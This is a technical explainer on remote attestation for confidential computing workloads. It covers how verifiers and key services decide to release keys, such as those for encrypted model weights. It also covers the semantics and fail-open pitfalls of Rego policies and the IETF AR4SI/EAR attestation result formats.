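# Attestation policies and the release of keys to confidential computing workloads

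## What happens between a hardware report and a released key?

Confidential computing means running software on a machine whose operator cannot read the software's memory. The processor keeps the memory of a protected area, or of a whole virtual machine, out of reach of the host's operating system. This protected environment is called a trusted execution environment (TEE). AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect virtual machines this way, and some NVIDIA GPUs have their own protected mode. The typical user rents a server from a cloud company and does not want that company, or anyone who breaks into its systems, to read the data.

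Protected memory is of little use to a remote customer who cannot tell whether the machine is a real TEE or whether it started the intended software. Remote attestation addresses this by having the hardware sign a report of what the machine has loaded, which someone elsewhere checks against a set of rules. Passing the check very often releases a decryption key, and in that case whoever writes the rules decides which machines can read the data.

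### The parties and what passes between them

The report contains measurements, which are cryptographic hashes of software or configuration, recorded when the machine loads it. Changing even one byte of the software changes the hash. Measuring is usually done in layers. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader before starting it, the bootloader measures the kernel, and so on, so no layer has to measure itself. The signed report, which also includes settings such as firmware versions, is called evidence, and each named value in it is a claim.

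The names for the parties come from *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), an architecture document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards. The attester is the machine that produces evidence. The verifier checks the evidence and reports a verdict. The relying party acts on the verdict, and here it is usually the service that holds the key. The verifier relies on two suppliers. The chip maker vouches that a given signing key belongs to its hardware, and whoever provides the reference values supplies the expected values that the verifier compares with the claims in the evidence.

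The architecture has two kinds of policy, each with its own owner. The verifier applies an appraisal policy to the evidence. The relying party then applies its own policy to the verifier's verdict, and if the relying party guards keys, this is a release policy. Under either policy, a claim may have to equal a reference value, fall within a range, belong to a list, or agree with another claim. A rule can therefore accept firmware version 12 or later, so a reference value need not be a single approved hash.

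### From request to wrapped key

*RFC 9334* lists protecting a machine-learning model among its standard uses. Suppose a company has trained a model and wants to run it on rented servers. It encrypts the model's weights, leaves the encrypted file in ordinary cloud storage, and puts the decryption key in a key service it controls. The exchange that follows is close to the one that Red Hat's *Introduction to attestation* and Ortiz's *Trustee* (2024) describe for Confidential Containers, an open-source project that runs packaged applications inside TEEs.

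1. A confidential virtual machine with a GPU starts on the rented server. The hardware measures the firmware and the other guest components as it loads them.
2. Software inside the machine asks the key service for the key to the weights. The service replies with a nonce, a random number that nobody could have predicted.
3. The machine generates a fresh key pair and keeps the private half in protected memory. The public half is the wrapping key.
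4. The machine collects the GPU's evidence first and hashes it. That hash, the nonce and the wrapping key all go, directly or as part of a combined hash, into a field of the processor's report that the guest may fill as it likes. The processor signs the whole.
5. The verifier checks that the signature leads back to the chip maker and that the nonce is the right one. It extracts the claims, compares them with the reference values under its appraisal policy, and issues a verdict.
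6. The key service applies its release policy to the verdict and to the name of the key that the machine asked for.
7. If the rule allows it, the service encrypts the key to the weights with the wrapping key and sends it back. The machine unwraps it and decrypts the weights inside protected memory.

Hashing the GPU's evidence into the processor's report binds the two together. According to Confidential Containers' *Attestation with Trustee*, the hash stops anyone from removing, replacing or recombining the GPU's evidence in transit. Without it, a host could pair a valid processor report with a report from a GPU in another machine.

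### If the nonce or the wrapping key is missing

Without either protection, anyone who has recorded valid evidence can send it again from an ordinary computer and receive the key, because evidence is only a signed file.

If the designers keep the wrapping key but drop the nonce, a recorded report is useless by itself, because the service encrypts its answer to a public key whose private half stays on the original machine. But an attacker who extracts that private key, for example through a bug in the guest software, can keep presenting the old report long after the machine is gone and collect every secret the report qualifies for until the company withdraws the matching reference values. With a nonce, the attacker needs a live, acceptable machine for each new request.

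A nonce proves only that the hardware signed the claims after the service chose that number. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the values in the claims may be much older. A measurement taken at boot describes the machine at boot, even if the signature is recent, so it may show no trace of an intruder who got in through a running application an hour later.

If the hardware's signature covers the nonce but not the wrapping key, an attacker can substitute its own key. The attacker starts a genuine machine with the approved software, or intercepts traffic to one that is already running, and passes it the key service's nonce. The machine returns fresh, accurate evidence, which the attacker forwards along with its own public key. The verifier finds nothing wrong, and the service encrypts the secret to the attacker's key. The nonce doesn't prevent this because the evidence is fresh, though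 it describes a different computer from the one that receives the secret. *RFC 9334* states the general requirement that evidence must be tied to its environment securely enough that nobody can trick the verifier into accepting claims from another, perhaps more trustworthy, environment. Sending the wrapping key beside the evidence does not meet this requirement, so the hardware's signature has to cover the wrapping key as well.

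### An acceptable machine and an authorised one

Steps 5 and 6 are separate decisions, though they are easy to confuse and one program may make both in a small deployment. The verifier first decides whether the machine is in an acceptable state, and the key service then decides whether that machine may have this particular key.

Birkholz and colleagues illustrate the gap with laptops. A company that attests devices before admitting them to its network wants to admit only the healthy laptops it owns, not every healthy laptop from a given manufacturer. The gap is wider in a public cloud, where anybody can rent the same processor and boot the same published guest image. A stranger who does so gets genuine evidence with the same measurements as the company's own machine. The verifier is right to approve that evidence, but if the release policy requires only the verifier's approval, the stranger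 also gets the weights.

In some designs, guests that will run entirely different applications normally produce the same measurements. In the design Red Hat describes, the hardware measures the guest system but not the application containers that the guest later downloads. Hashing an image of several gigabytes would slow every start, and putting its hash in the launch evidence would require a separate virtual machine image for each application. Encryption or signatures protect the containers instead. The release policy therefore needs something else to tell the guests apart, such as a workload identifier that the evidence also covers.

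*RFC 9334* allows the verifier to pass on either a bare yes or no or a fuller set of claims. A bare yes is enough for a service that gives every acceptable machine the same secret, but a service that holds keys for several models or customers also needs the claims.

Writing the two rules separately also has a practical benefit, which Confidential Containers cites to explain why its key service, Trustee, has two policies. The rule for comparing claims with reference values depends on the hardware and on how the guest boots, and most users can leave it unchanged. The rule for which workload should receive which secret depends on the user's own circumstances and has little to do with processors. The two rules usually require different people's knowledge, since a security engineer who knows what each register of an Intel chip records seldom knows which team may run which model.

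The rules for accepting evidence and for releasing keys should both deny by default. In *RFC 9334*, the relying party treats an attester as non-compliant until an authentic attestation result satisfies its policy. NVIDIA's *Attestation* describes a Trustee default that denies any client without valid TEE evidence. That default checks only whether the evidence is valid. No general default can safely decide which keys a client should receive, because no software vendor can know which of a customer's machines should hold which key.

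### Who carries the evidence

Evidence can reach the verifier in two ways. In the background-check model, the workload sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it unread to the verifier and receives the verdict. In the passport model, the workload sends its evidence directly to the verifier, receives a signed verdict called an attestation token, and presents it to the relying party. Ortiz shows that Trustee can work either way. One installation can verify the evidence and release the key, or a workload can take a token from one installation to another that holds the secrets.

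| | Background check | Passport |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes evidence to the verifier | The relying party | The workload |
| What the relying party receives from the workload | Evidence, which it forwards unread | A signed verdict |
| Reuse | A new check for each request is the natural pattern | One verdict can serve several relying parties |
| Main exposure | The relying party handles possibly sensitive evidence | The verdict ages, and someone else may present it |

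A passport is convenient when one workload needs secrets from several services, and it reduces the verifier's work, but approval takes longer to withdraw. Suppose the company learns that a kernel is vulnerable and immediately removes the kernel's reference value. A machine that obtained its verdict five minutes earlier can still use it until the verdict expires or is older than the relying party will accept. A passport can also be stolen, which raises the same problem as the wrapping key. *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026), a draft IETF specification, requires the verdict to identify the environment that the verifier appraised. On the passport route, it also calls for that environment to add its own signature over the verifier's, which a thief who holds only the token cannot do.

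### Sealing, and why updates break it

All this machinery invites the question of why anyone needs a verifier and a key service. An older and simpler method does without them. Most PCs and many servers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security processor with a set of Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs). Software cannot write a PCR directly. It can only extend it, which replaces the old value with a hash of the old value and the new measurement together:

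new PCR value = hash(old PCR value, measurement)

The final value thus depends on everything the machine has measured into that register since it was switched on, and on the order of those measurements. *Policy-Sealed Data*, by Santos, Rodrigues and colleagues, describes two operations that use PCR values to protect a secret. *Seal* encrypts the secret and binds it to the current values. *Unseal* decrypts it only on the same TPM, and only if the registers hold those values again. The acceptance rule is an equality test and is part of the encrypted object.

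Legitimate changes look exactly like tampering. wolfSSL's *TPM 2.0 Sealing Policies with wolfTPM* (2026) describes how a routine BIOS update, new kernel or bootloader patch changes a register, so the secret no longer unseals. An administrator could reseal the secret to the values expected after the update, but only if those values were predictable. *Brave New Trusted Boot World* (2022), a design document for Linux, explains why predicting them was hard. The common bootloader GRUB measured the path it took through its own configuration as well as the code it loaded, and most distributions generated part of the boot image locally, so it differed from machine to machine. There was also no mechanism to reseal every application's secrets before an update and retire the old copies afterwards. If the old copies survive, an attacker who can boot and exploit the old system can still unseal them.

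The equality test also fails because work in a data centre moves between machines. Santos and colleagues note that a customer who suspends a virtual machine and seals its state cannot resume it on another server, or on the same server after a hypervisor upgrade. If the company with the model weights used sealing, it would need a separate sealed copy of the key for every server and would have to redo them all with every patch.

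One fix keeps the TPM but moves the expected PCR values out of the sealed object. The secret is bound to a public key, and the TPM unseals it when given a signature, made with the matching private key, over the machine's current PCR values. *Dropping pcr-oracle in user space Full Disk Encryption* (Planas, 2026) describes this arrangement in the Linux distribution openSUSE. A small file on the boot partition lists the expected values with a signature, and an update supplies a new file but leaves the sealed disk password unchanged.

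Santos and colleagues went further in Excalibur, a research system from 2012. Customers encrypt data under a readable condition, for example that the hypervisor is CloudVisor and the country is Germany. A central monitor attests each server when it reboots, looks up its measurements in a database, and issues credentials for the matching attributes. After an upgrade, somebody adds the new hypervisor's hash to the database, and existing data can still be decrypted. Santos and colleagues estimate that the monitor would take about 15 seconds to handle 10,000 servers rebooting at once. However, the condition is still fixed when the data is encrypted.

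With a modern key service, the weights stay encrypted under the same key, while the reference values, the appraisal policy and the release policy sit in services where an administrator can edit them. When a kernel patch arrives, the company adds the new measurement, restarts its machines in batches, and then deletes the old measurement so that the unpatched kernel no longer qualifies. Nobody has to change the encrypted file or visit a server. These policies can also express rules that sealing could not, such as a minimum firmware version or a different decision for each key.

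An editable policy, kept separate from the secret, creates a risk that sealing mostly avoided, because a sealed secret has no rule that an administrator can quietly loosen later. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an attacker who can modify the rules or the reference values can defeat the attestation, however good the hardware. The attacker can do this by adding one hash to the list of acceptable ones, without forging a report or breaking any encryption.

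## What does an acceptance rule written in Rego mean?

Reviewers need to know exactly what each line of a policy accepts, because one extra hash can cause a key to be released to the wrong machine. Intel's verifier, Confidential Containers' Trustee and several others use policies written in Rego. The Open Policy Agent (OPA) project designed Rego for many kinds of decisions, from web requests to cloud configuration. OPA's *Policy Language* traces Rego to Datalog, a database query language, which it extends to nested documents in JSON, a common text format for structured data. A Rego policy states conditions instead of listing steps, and the software that evaluates it searches for values that satisfy them. Most misreadings of these policies concern what happens when the search finds no such values.

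### Reading a policy

A policy uses two documents, `input` and `data`. `input` holds the facts of the current request, which in an attestation service are the claims. According to Intel's *Attestation Policies V2* (2024), Intel Trust Authority gathers the claims from the processor and any GPUs into one JSON document, which becomes the policy's `input`. `data` holds both the information the service loads beforehand, such as a list of approved hashes, and the results of the policy's own rules.

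Suppose `input` is `{"tee": "tdx", "kernel": "b27c", "debug": false}` and `data.good_kernels` is `["a1f0", "b27c"]`. (Real hashes are much longer.) The following policy accepts the machine.

```
package demo

default allow := false

allow if {
    input.tee == "tdx"
    input.kernel in data.good_kernels
}

allow if {
    input.tee == "snp"
    input.kernel in data.good_kernels
    input.debug == false
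}
```

The `package` line gives the policy a namespace, so a program queries `data.demo.allow` to get the result. Each `allow if` starts a rule, and the lines in braces are its body. Lines within a body are joined by "and", so all of them must hold. Bodies under the same name are joined by "or", so `allow` is true if either body holds, and the order of the bodies makes no difference. Here the first body holds and the second does not. If neither had held, the `default` line would have made `allow` false.

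An extra body can therefore only add a way for `allow` to become true. The files in a package can sit in different directories, so a reviewer who reads one file may miss a body in another. An author cannot block a machine by adding `allow := false if input.revoked`, because if another body makes `allow` true for the same machine, the rule has two values and OPA returns an error. The blocking condition has to go into every accepting body. Authors can instead chain bodies with `else`, which stops evaluation at the first body that holds, but the OPA project recommends using it sparingly.

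In Rego, `:=` assigns a value to a name, `==` compares two values, and `=` does either, depending on context. Dots access nested claims, and brackets do the same for names that contain hyphens, as in `input.nvgpu["x-nvidia-gpu-driver-version"]`. Text comparisons are case-sensitive, so an uppercase hash doesn't match the same hash in lowercase.

### When a claim is missing

A Rego expression or rule can be true, false or undefined. An expression is undefined when it refers to an absent value, and a rule without a default is undefined when none of its bodies holds. A body fails if any of its lines is false or undefined.

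In this example, the claim `debug` is true when the machine's operator can inspect the protected memory. Each rule in the policy below appears to require that debugging is off.

```
default allow := false
allow if input.debug == false
same if input.debug == false
differs if input.debug != true
negated if not input.debug
```

| Rule | `debug` is false | `debug` is true | `debug` is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
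| `same` (comparison with `==`) | true | undefined | undefined |
| `differs` (comparison with `!=`) | true | undefined | undefined |
| `negated` (`not`) | true | undefined | **true** |
| `allow` (comparison with a default) | true | false | false |

The result for `differs` surprises many programmers, who would expect a missing value to be unequal to true. In Rego, a comparison with a missing value is undefined. But `not` succeeds whenever the expression after it is false or undefined, so the `negated` rule accepts a machine whose evidence contains no `debug` claim. This rule fails open, meaning it grants access when its input is missing, while the comparisons fail closed.

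A claim may be missing because the evidence comes from another maker's chip, a software update renamed the claim, or the policy's author mistyped it. If the author types `debgu` instead of `debug`, `not input.debgu` is true for every machine. The comparison `input.debgu == false` would refuse every machine, and somebody would notice at the first test.

Rego's `not` is useful for detecting missing values. Open Policy Agent's *Rego Keyword Examples* includes a policy that reports "missing email" when `not input.email` succeeds, and a verifier can use the same form to flag evidence that lacks a GPU report. This form tests little more than presence, because a bare value on a line succeeds unless it is false or undefined. The number 0 and the string `"false"` therefore both succeed.

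A default of false protects only against the case in which no body holds. It does nothing about a body that holds for the wrong reason. Kosli, a company that checks software releases against Rego policies, warns about one such case in documentation it updated in November 2026. A policy collects objections in a set and allows the request if the set is empty:

```
default allow := false
violations contains "old firmware" if input.firmware < 12
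allow if count(violations) == 0
```

`contains` adds a message to the set whenever its condition holds. If the firmware claim is missing, the comparison is undefined and OPA adds no message. The set is then empty, so `allow` is true even though nothing has checked the firmware. Kosli fixes this by basing `allow` on a condition that must be true, here `input.firmware >= 12`, and using the set of objections only to explain refusals.

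Errors inside functions have the same effect, because OPA by default treats the result as undefined and continues. Suppose a rule named `stale` parses a date and checks whether it is too old, and `allow` requires `not stale`. If the function cannot parse the date, `stale` is undefined and the machine passes. OPA has a strict mode in which such an error halts the evaluation, but the calling program has to switch it on.

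A default can also do harm when it replaces a missing claim. If a policy contains `default debug := false` and then `debug := input.debug`, it treats a machine with no `debug` claim as having debugging off. The default for a missing claim should be the value that leads to refusal.

Negation has a further complication, and its answer changed in 2026. Consider this line, in which `lower` converts text to small letters:

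```
allow if not startswith(lower(input.build), "debug")
```

Traditionally, OPA evaluates `input.build` and `lower(...)` before it applies `not`, so if `build` is missing, the whole body fails and the rule refuses the machine. OPA 1.17.0 added an optional line, `import future.keywords.not`, which puts the entire expression under the `not`. With this import, the condition "the build name does not start with debug" succeeds when there is no build name. The Open Policy Agent project presents the change as a fix for a long-standing flaw. It improves rules that list reasons to refuse, because a reason can now apply even when a claim is missing, but in a rule that grants access it turns the refusal for a missing claim into an acceptance. Anyone adding the import to an existing policy should check every `not` in the accepting rules.

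If a rule has no default, the calling program receives undefined and must handle it. Kosli treats an undefined `allow` as an error, not a denial. Treating it as a denial is also safe, but the policy's author may not know how the program that runs the policy will handle undefined, which is a good reason to write the default line every time.

### Some GPUs, every GPU, no GPUs

Evidence often contains lists, such as a list with one entry for each GPU. A `some` expression is true if at least one entry satisfies the conditions, and an `every` expression is true if all of them do. In this example, `secboot` records whether a GPU started with secure boot, a check on its firmware.

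```
any_good if {
    some gpu in input.gpus
    gpu.secboot == true
}

all_good if {
    every gpu in input.gpus {
        gpu.secboot == true
    }
}
```

| `input.gpus` | `any_good` | `all_good` |
|---|---|---|
| Two GPUs, both with `secboot` true | true | true |
| Two GPUs, one true and one false | true | undefined |
| An empty list | undefined | **true** |
| Missing | undefined | undefined |

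`every` holds over an empty list because no entry breaks the condition. A machine that reports no GPUs would therefore satisfy a rule meant to guarantee that its GPUs are sound, so a policy for an eight-GPU server should also require `count(input.gpus) == 8`. `every` does fail if an entry lacks the `secboot` claim, because the comparison is undefined for that entry.

People often write `some` when they mean `every`, especially with `!=`. Open Policy Agent (OPA) illustrates the mistake with a rule that is supposed to exclude an application called "bitcoin-miner". The faulty version succeeds if the machine runs any application with a different name, even if it also runs "bitcoin-miner". Similarly, `some gpu in input.gpus` followed by `gpu.debug != true` holds if just one GPU out of eight has debugging off. OPA doesn't allow `not` directly before `every`, so to check whether any GPU fails a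 check, the author writes `some gpu in input.gpus` and puts the negated check on the next line.

Many policies express "some" with an underscore, which stands for any position in a list. Each underscore is independent of the others. The rule below is meant to check the digest in register 0 of a TPM:

```
boot_ok if {
    input.pcrs[_].index == 0
    input.pcrs[_].digest == "f702"
}
```

The rule succeeds if one register has index 0 and any register, perhaps a different one, has the digest `f702`. An attacker who can extend a register that the policy was not meant to check might therefore satisfy the digest test. The fix is to pick one register first, with `some pcr in input.pcrs`, and then test its `pcr.index` and `pcr.digest`.

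### Membership and position

Suppose the approved security versions of a firmware module are 2 and 3. Two rules that look nearly alike give opposite answers:

```
approved := [2, 3]
by_value if input.svn in approved
by_position if approved[input.svn]
```

| `input.svn` | `by_value` | `by_position` |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | undefined | **true** |
| 1 | undefined | **true** |
| 2 | true | undefined |
| 3 | true | undefined |

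`in` tests whether the value occurs in the list. Brackets after a list fetch the entry at a given position, counting from zero. For version 0, `approved[0]` is the number 2, which is neither false nor undefined, so the line succeeds. For version 2, the line is undefined because the list has no entry at position 2. The second rule therefore admits the old versions that the author wanted to keep out and refuses the approved ones. Intel's sample policy for TDX uses this form.

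The error is easy to make because the bracket form is correct for a set, which Rego writes in braces. With `approved := {2, 3}`, `approved[input.svn]` tests membership, because a set has no positions. A reader has to find where `approved` gets its value to know which test the line performs. `in` tests membership whether `approved` is a list or a set. If the right-hand side is present but is not a collection, for instance because a claim that should be a list arrives as plain text, `in` gives false. With an object, `in` searches the values and ignores the names, so `"GPU-0" in input.gpus` is false when `GPU-0` is the name under which the object stores a GPU's claims.

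### The programs that evaluate Rego

Intel Trust Authority runs OPA itself, but there are other interpreters. Microsoft's *Regorus* describes one written in Rust and designed with confidential computing in mind. The customer has to trust any code that runs inside a TEE, so Regorus lets developers leave out components they do not need, which reduces its example program from 6.3 to 1.9 megabytes. Microsoft also tests it on the policies of Azure Container Instances, its service for running containers. One policy took an average of 4.6 milliseconds in Regorus and 45.2 in OPA, each timed as a complete command. That difference will rarely matter to a key service, which evaluates a policy once per request.

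More importantly, two engines, or two versions of one engine, can evaluate the same policy differently. Regorus 0.9.1 passes the test suite of OPA 1.2.0 apart from certain built-in functions, but OPA had reached version 1.18.2 by July 2026, according to NewReleases' *github open-policy-agent/opa v1.18.2*. OPA introduced its new treatment of `not` between those versions. The two engines have handled negation differently before. An early Regorus test, which Microsoft marked as incompatible with OPA, required `not` to succeed on a list containing an undefined value. OPA's own behavior has also varied between versions. In March 2026 its developers withdrew a change to rule lookup because it had caused unexpected lookup failures for some users, as NewReleases' *github open-policy-agent/opa v1.14.1* records. A policy that passes its tests on a laptop therefore needs the same tests on the engine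 and version that the verifier runs.

Open Policy Agent (OPA) remains under the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, although its main developers have changed employer. In August 2025 its creators and many of their colleagues from the company Styra joined Apple, which uses OPA to control access to its cloud services. In a note to the OPA community, they promised that the licence and governance would not change and that monthly releases would continue.

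Published policies use two versions of Rego's syntax. Version 1, the default since OPA 1.0, requires `if` before a rule's body and `contains` in rules that build a set. Version 0 allowed `allow { ... }` and `deny[msg] { ... }`, which mean the same as `allow if { ... }` and `deny contains msg if { ... }`. The line `import rego.v1`, which opens most of Intel's examples, makes an older OPA apply the new requirements. Open Policy Agent's *v0 Backwards Compatibility* advises most users against running OPA in v0 compatibility mode, but makes an exception for services whose customers supply their own Rego. Attestation services fall under this exception, so old policies may stay in use for some time.

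### Functions a verifier withholds

OPA has built-in functions for arithmetic, text, dates and other jobs, including `http.send`, which makes a web request, and `net.lookup_ip_addr`, which looks up an internet address. In a hosted attestation service, the customer writes the policy but the provider's servers run it. A hostile customer could use `http.send` to probe the provider's internal network, and a careless one could leak claims to an outside server or hold up every request while a slow site responds. Intel permits only a short list of functions because, it says, others could reach information outside the policy engine or compromise the system's security.

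Network calls also make a verdict impossible to reproduce, even when everyone involved is honest, because the result depends on what a server replied at that moment. An auditor who reruns the policy a month later may get a different answer. For this reason, Kosli refuses network functions, random numbers and the system clock. It supplies the time of the request as part of `input`, and keeps that input so that anyone with access can replay the decision in ordinary OPA. Intel does allow policies to read the clock. This permits useful rules, such as requiring a processor's security updates to be no more than a year old, but identical evidence can then pass one day and fail the next, so an auditor checking the verdict needs to know when the service reached it.

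## How does a verifier state a verdict that another service can act on?

A rule such as `input.kernel in data.good_kernels` works only if every machine reports its kernel under the name `kernel`, and hardware makers have not agreed on such names. Evidence in Arm's Platform Security Architecture (PSA) format contains a list of software components, each with a hash called `measurement-value`, and a life-cycle number, where 12288 means the device is in its secured state. A TPM reports register values, which can be interpreted only by someone who knows what the machine measured into each register. A company that rents several kinds of server would need a different release policy for each kind and would have to revise a policy whenever the maker changed its format.

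Alternatively, the verifier can read each maker's claims and report its conclusions in a common vocabulary, so that the key service can apply one rule to all makers. Two IETF drafts from May 2026 describe how to do this. *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (AR4SI), by Voit and colleagues, defines the vocabulary. *EAT Attestation Results*, by Fossati, Voit and colleagues, defines the EAR, a signed message that carries conclusions expressed in that vocabulary. Both drafts are unfinished, and the security and privacy sections of AR4SI still contain only placeholder text.

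### Eight claims and four tiers

Under AR4SI, the verifier gives a whole number from −128 to 127 to each of up to eight aspects of the machine. The draft calls these numbers trustworthiness claims, and a set of them is a trustworthiness vector. The main values are:

| Claim | Affirming | Warning | Contraindicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| `instance-identity` | 2: known device, no known compromise | | 96: known but untrustworthy; 97: unknown, though the verifier should know it |
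| `configuration` | 2: approved; 3: no known vulnerabilities | 32: known vulnerabilities; 36: security settings unavailable to the verifier | 96: unacceptable vulnerabilities |
| `executables` | 2: only approved code during and after boot; 3: only approved code during boot | 32: genuine code with known bugs; 33: unrecognised code | 96: code the verifier rejects |
| `file-system` | 2: only approved files | 32: unrecognised files | 96: files the verifier rejects |
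| `hardware` | 2: genuine | 32: genuine, with known vulnerabilities | 96: known but untrustworthy; 97: unknown, though the verifier should know it |
| `runtime-opaque` | 2: encrypted memory that the host cannot read | 32: memory hidden from other guests but not from the host's operator | 96: memory visible on the host |
| `storage-opaque` | 2: stored secrets encrypted under hardware-protected keys | 32: encrypted without such keys | 96: some secrets unencrypted |
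| `sourced-data` | 2: all essential outside data comes from attested, affirmed machines | 32: some comes from unattested sources or ones with warnings | 96: some comes from sources the verifier rejects |

Each number belongs to one of four tiers.

| Tier | Values the draft reserves for standard reasons | Values for a verifier's own reasons |
|---|---|---|
| None: no conclusion | −1, 0 and 1 | |
| Affirming | 2 to 31 | −32 to −2 |
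| Warning | 32 to 95 | −96 to −33 |
| Contraindicated: explicitly untrustworthy | 96 to 127 | −128 to −97 |

In the "none" tier, 0 means that the evidence was insufficient, 1 that it contained something the verifier could not evaluate, and −1 that the verifier itself malfunctioned. A relying party should treat 0 exactly like a missing claim. A few other values, such as 99 for evidence that fails its cryptographic check, also apply to every claim.

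The negative ranges let a verifier give a reason that the standard doesn't define, and a relying party that doesn't recognise the reason can still act on the tier. They also make it unsafe for a release policy to check only an upper bound. Someone might write `executables < 32` to test for the affirming tier, because larger positive numbers are worse, but that rule also accepts −128, which is contraindicated, and −1, which is a malfunction. A safe rule lists the values it accepts, for example `executables in {2, 3}`, or tests both ends of both affirming ranges.

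Voit and colleagues deliberately kept the list of values short. They include a value only if it could change a relying party's decision, and they expect that verifiers would each support different parts of a longer list. A verifier assigns one number to each claim, starting with the contraindicated tier and moving to a better tier only if nothing in the worse one applies.

A claim can also be implicit. For a confidential virtual machine, the hardware's signature already implies that the host cannot read the machine's memory, so the verifier may omit `runtime-opaque`, and the relying party should add it. A Rego rule that requires `runtime-opaque` to equal 2 would reject the machine if the claim were missing. A relying party may also discard a `runtime-opaque` claim about a computer that has only a TPM, because a TPM cannot support that conclusion.

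### A token worked by hand

An EAR is a kind of Entity Attestation Token (EAT), an existing IETF format for signed claims. It comes either as JSON or in CBOR, a compact binary format that replaces most of the field names with numbers. Suppose a verifier has appraised the company's model server, which has a processor with outdated firmware and a sound GPU. The JSON version, before signing, might read:

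```
{
  "eat_profile": "tag:ietf.org,2026:rats/ear#04",
  "iat": 1780000000,
  "ear_verifier_id": {"developer": "example.com", "build": "7.1"},
  "ear_status": "warning",
  "submods": {
    "cpu": {
      "ear_status": "warning",
      "ear_trustworthiness_vector": {"hardware": 32, "executables": 3},
      "ear_appraisal_policy_ids": ["https://example.com/policy/41"]
    },
    "gpu": {
      "ear_status": "affirming",
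      "ear_trustworthiness_vector": {"hardware": 2, "configuration": 2},
      "ear_appraisal_policy_ids": ["https://example.com/policy/17"]
    }
  }
}
```

The first three fields give the version of the format, the time of issue in seconds since 1970, and the software that produced the verdict. `submods` holds one record, or submodule, for each component that the verifier appraised separately. Each record has its own status and vector, and may list, in order, the policies that the verifier applied to produce them. The list contains only identifiers, which an auditor can later use to look up the rules.

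In the processor's record, 32 is a warning and 3 is affirming. A record's status may be no better than its worst claim, so this one can be "warning" or "contraindicated" but not "affirming". The GPU's two claims and its status are all affirming. The optional top-level status may be no better than the worst status among the records, which makes it a warning. A key service that requires an affirming top-level status refuses this machine, while one that reads only the GPU's record releases the key.

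The worst claim has to set the limit on the overall status because good results in one area cannot make up for a failure in another. If an attacker boots a malicious kernel on a genuine, fully patched processor, the verifier might issue seven affirming claims and one contraindicated claim, and averaging them would hide the contraindicated one. The verifier may also choose a status below the limit.

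The "none" tier is hard to place in this ranking. In one example from Fossati and colleagues, a record with only one claim in its vector is affirming, so missing claims evidently do not lower the status. The Go library documented in Veraison's *ear* (2025) goes further and skips every claim in the "none" tier when it adjusts the status. If the verifier malfunctions while checking the executables and records −1, an affirming status therefore stays affirming.

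### What the tiers leave out

If the verifier approves the kernels `a1f0` and `b27c`, machines with either kernel get the same 3 for `executables`, so a key service that is meant to release the weights only to `b27c` cannot tell them apart. A hardware value of 32 doesn't identify the vulnerability, which may be irrelevant to one customer and disastrous for another. Two verifiers may also give the same machine different numbers, because under AR4SI a verifier should publish what kinds of evaluation it performs but need not show its logic.

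A status can also be affirming when nobody has checked the workload. One example concerns Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), in which the protected virtual machine is called a realm. The verifier may have reference values for Arm's platform but not for the customer's software. It then affirms only the realm's `instance-identity` and makes no claim about its executables, but the realm's status is still affirming. Fossati and colleagues leave it to the relying party to complete the appraisal. A release policy should therefore also require the `executables` claim, because a policy that tests only the status would give the key to any software in a realm the verifier recognises.

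The drafts let the verifier send the detail missing from the vector alongside it. An EAR can include claims copied from the evidence, claims the verifier has added, or all of the original evidence. AR4SI recommends linking each addition to the trustworthiness claim it explains. The key service can then use the copied claims to compare the kernel's hash.

Using detailed claims brings back the makers' own names and formats, which the vector was meant to hide. Voit and colleagues expect relying parties to be unable to interpret most raw supporting information. A reasonable compromise is to use the vector for the processor and firmware, where the customer has little to add, and detailed claims for the identity of the workload. Including the original evidence also reduces privacy, and the EAR draft recommends that verifiers be able to leave it out.

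### The sample policy in the EAR draft

An appendix to the EAR draft contains a short Rego policy for relying parties. It checks the token's signature against the keys of trusted verifiers, decodes the token, and selects the record of one attester. It returns an object containing the vector and whether the signature was valid and the status is affirming, each in its own field. A comment marks where the reader should add conditions on the vector.

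The policy is a useful sketch but unsafe as a release policy, because a bad signature doesn't make it fail. It assigns the result of the signature check to a variable, and in Rego an assignment succeeds even when the value is false. A forged token therefore yields `"verified": false` next to `"appraisal-status": true`, and a program that reads only the second field accepts the forgery. The policy also takes the trusted keys from `input`, the same document that contains the token. If the machine requesting the secret can fill in that document, it can supply its own key. The policy also doesn't check the token's expiry time or a nonce.

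The draft's sample token does not produce the result that the draft prints. The decoded token contains the older field name `ear.status`, while the policy looks for `ear_status`, so the whole rule is undefined. The mismatch fails closed here, but a format change like this can break a working policy.

A version that makes a decision could look like this:

```
default allow := false

allow if {
    io.jwt.verify_es256(input.ear_token, json.marshal(data.trusted_verifiers))
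    [_, payload, _] := io.jwt.decode(input.ear_token)
    payload.exp > time.now_ns() / 1000000000
    cpu := payload.submods.cpu
    cpu.eat_nonce == input.nonce
    cpu.ear_status == "affirming"
    cpu.ear_trustworthiness_vector.executables in {2, 3}
}
```

The signature check is on its own line, so the rule fails if the check returns false. The keys come from `data`, which the key service controls. The expiry time, `exp`, is optional in an EAR, but this rule rejects a token without it. The rule reads the nonce from the processor's record because that nonce shows that the evidence is fresh. An EAR can have another nonce at the top level, which shows only that the verdict is fresh.

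The key service must still identify which wrapping key belongs to the machine. An EAR extension defined by the Veraison project has a field for the public half of a key that the verifier has successfully checked.

### Veraison's schemes and policies

Veraison is an open-source project that builds components for verifiers, including software that creates and reads EARs. It joined the Confidential Computing Consortium, a Linux Foundation community, in May 2022, according to the consortium's *The CCC Welcomes the Veraison Project* (2022).

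A verifier made from Veraison's components works in stages:

1. Before any machine attests, chip makers and software suppliers submit reference values and the keys for checking evidence signatures. Veraison stores them.
2. When evidence arrives, code for that type of hardware, called a scheme, extracts the claims and uses them to find the right keys and reference values.
3. The scheme checks the signature, compares the claims with the reference values, and fills in the status and the vector.
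4. If the customer, or tenant, has an active policy for that scheme, Veraison applies it to the scheme's result.

To support new hardware, a developer writes a plugin that defines how Veraison processes the evidence and stores the matching reference values and keys. Trustee uses the same design. *TrustMee* (2026) criticises it because each plugin runs inside the part of the verifier that everyone has to trust. A compromised plugin could impersonate other platforms or take over the verifier, and operators must keep every plugin up to date. *TrustMee* proposes sending the checking code with the attestation request and running it in a sandbox. This limits the damage that compromised code can do, but the verifier must still decide whose code to accept.

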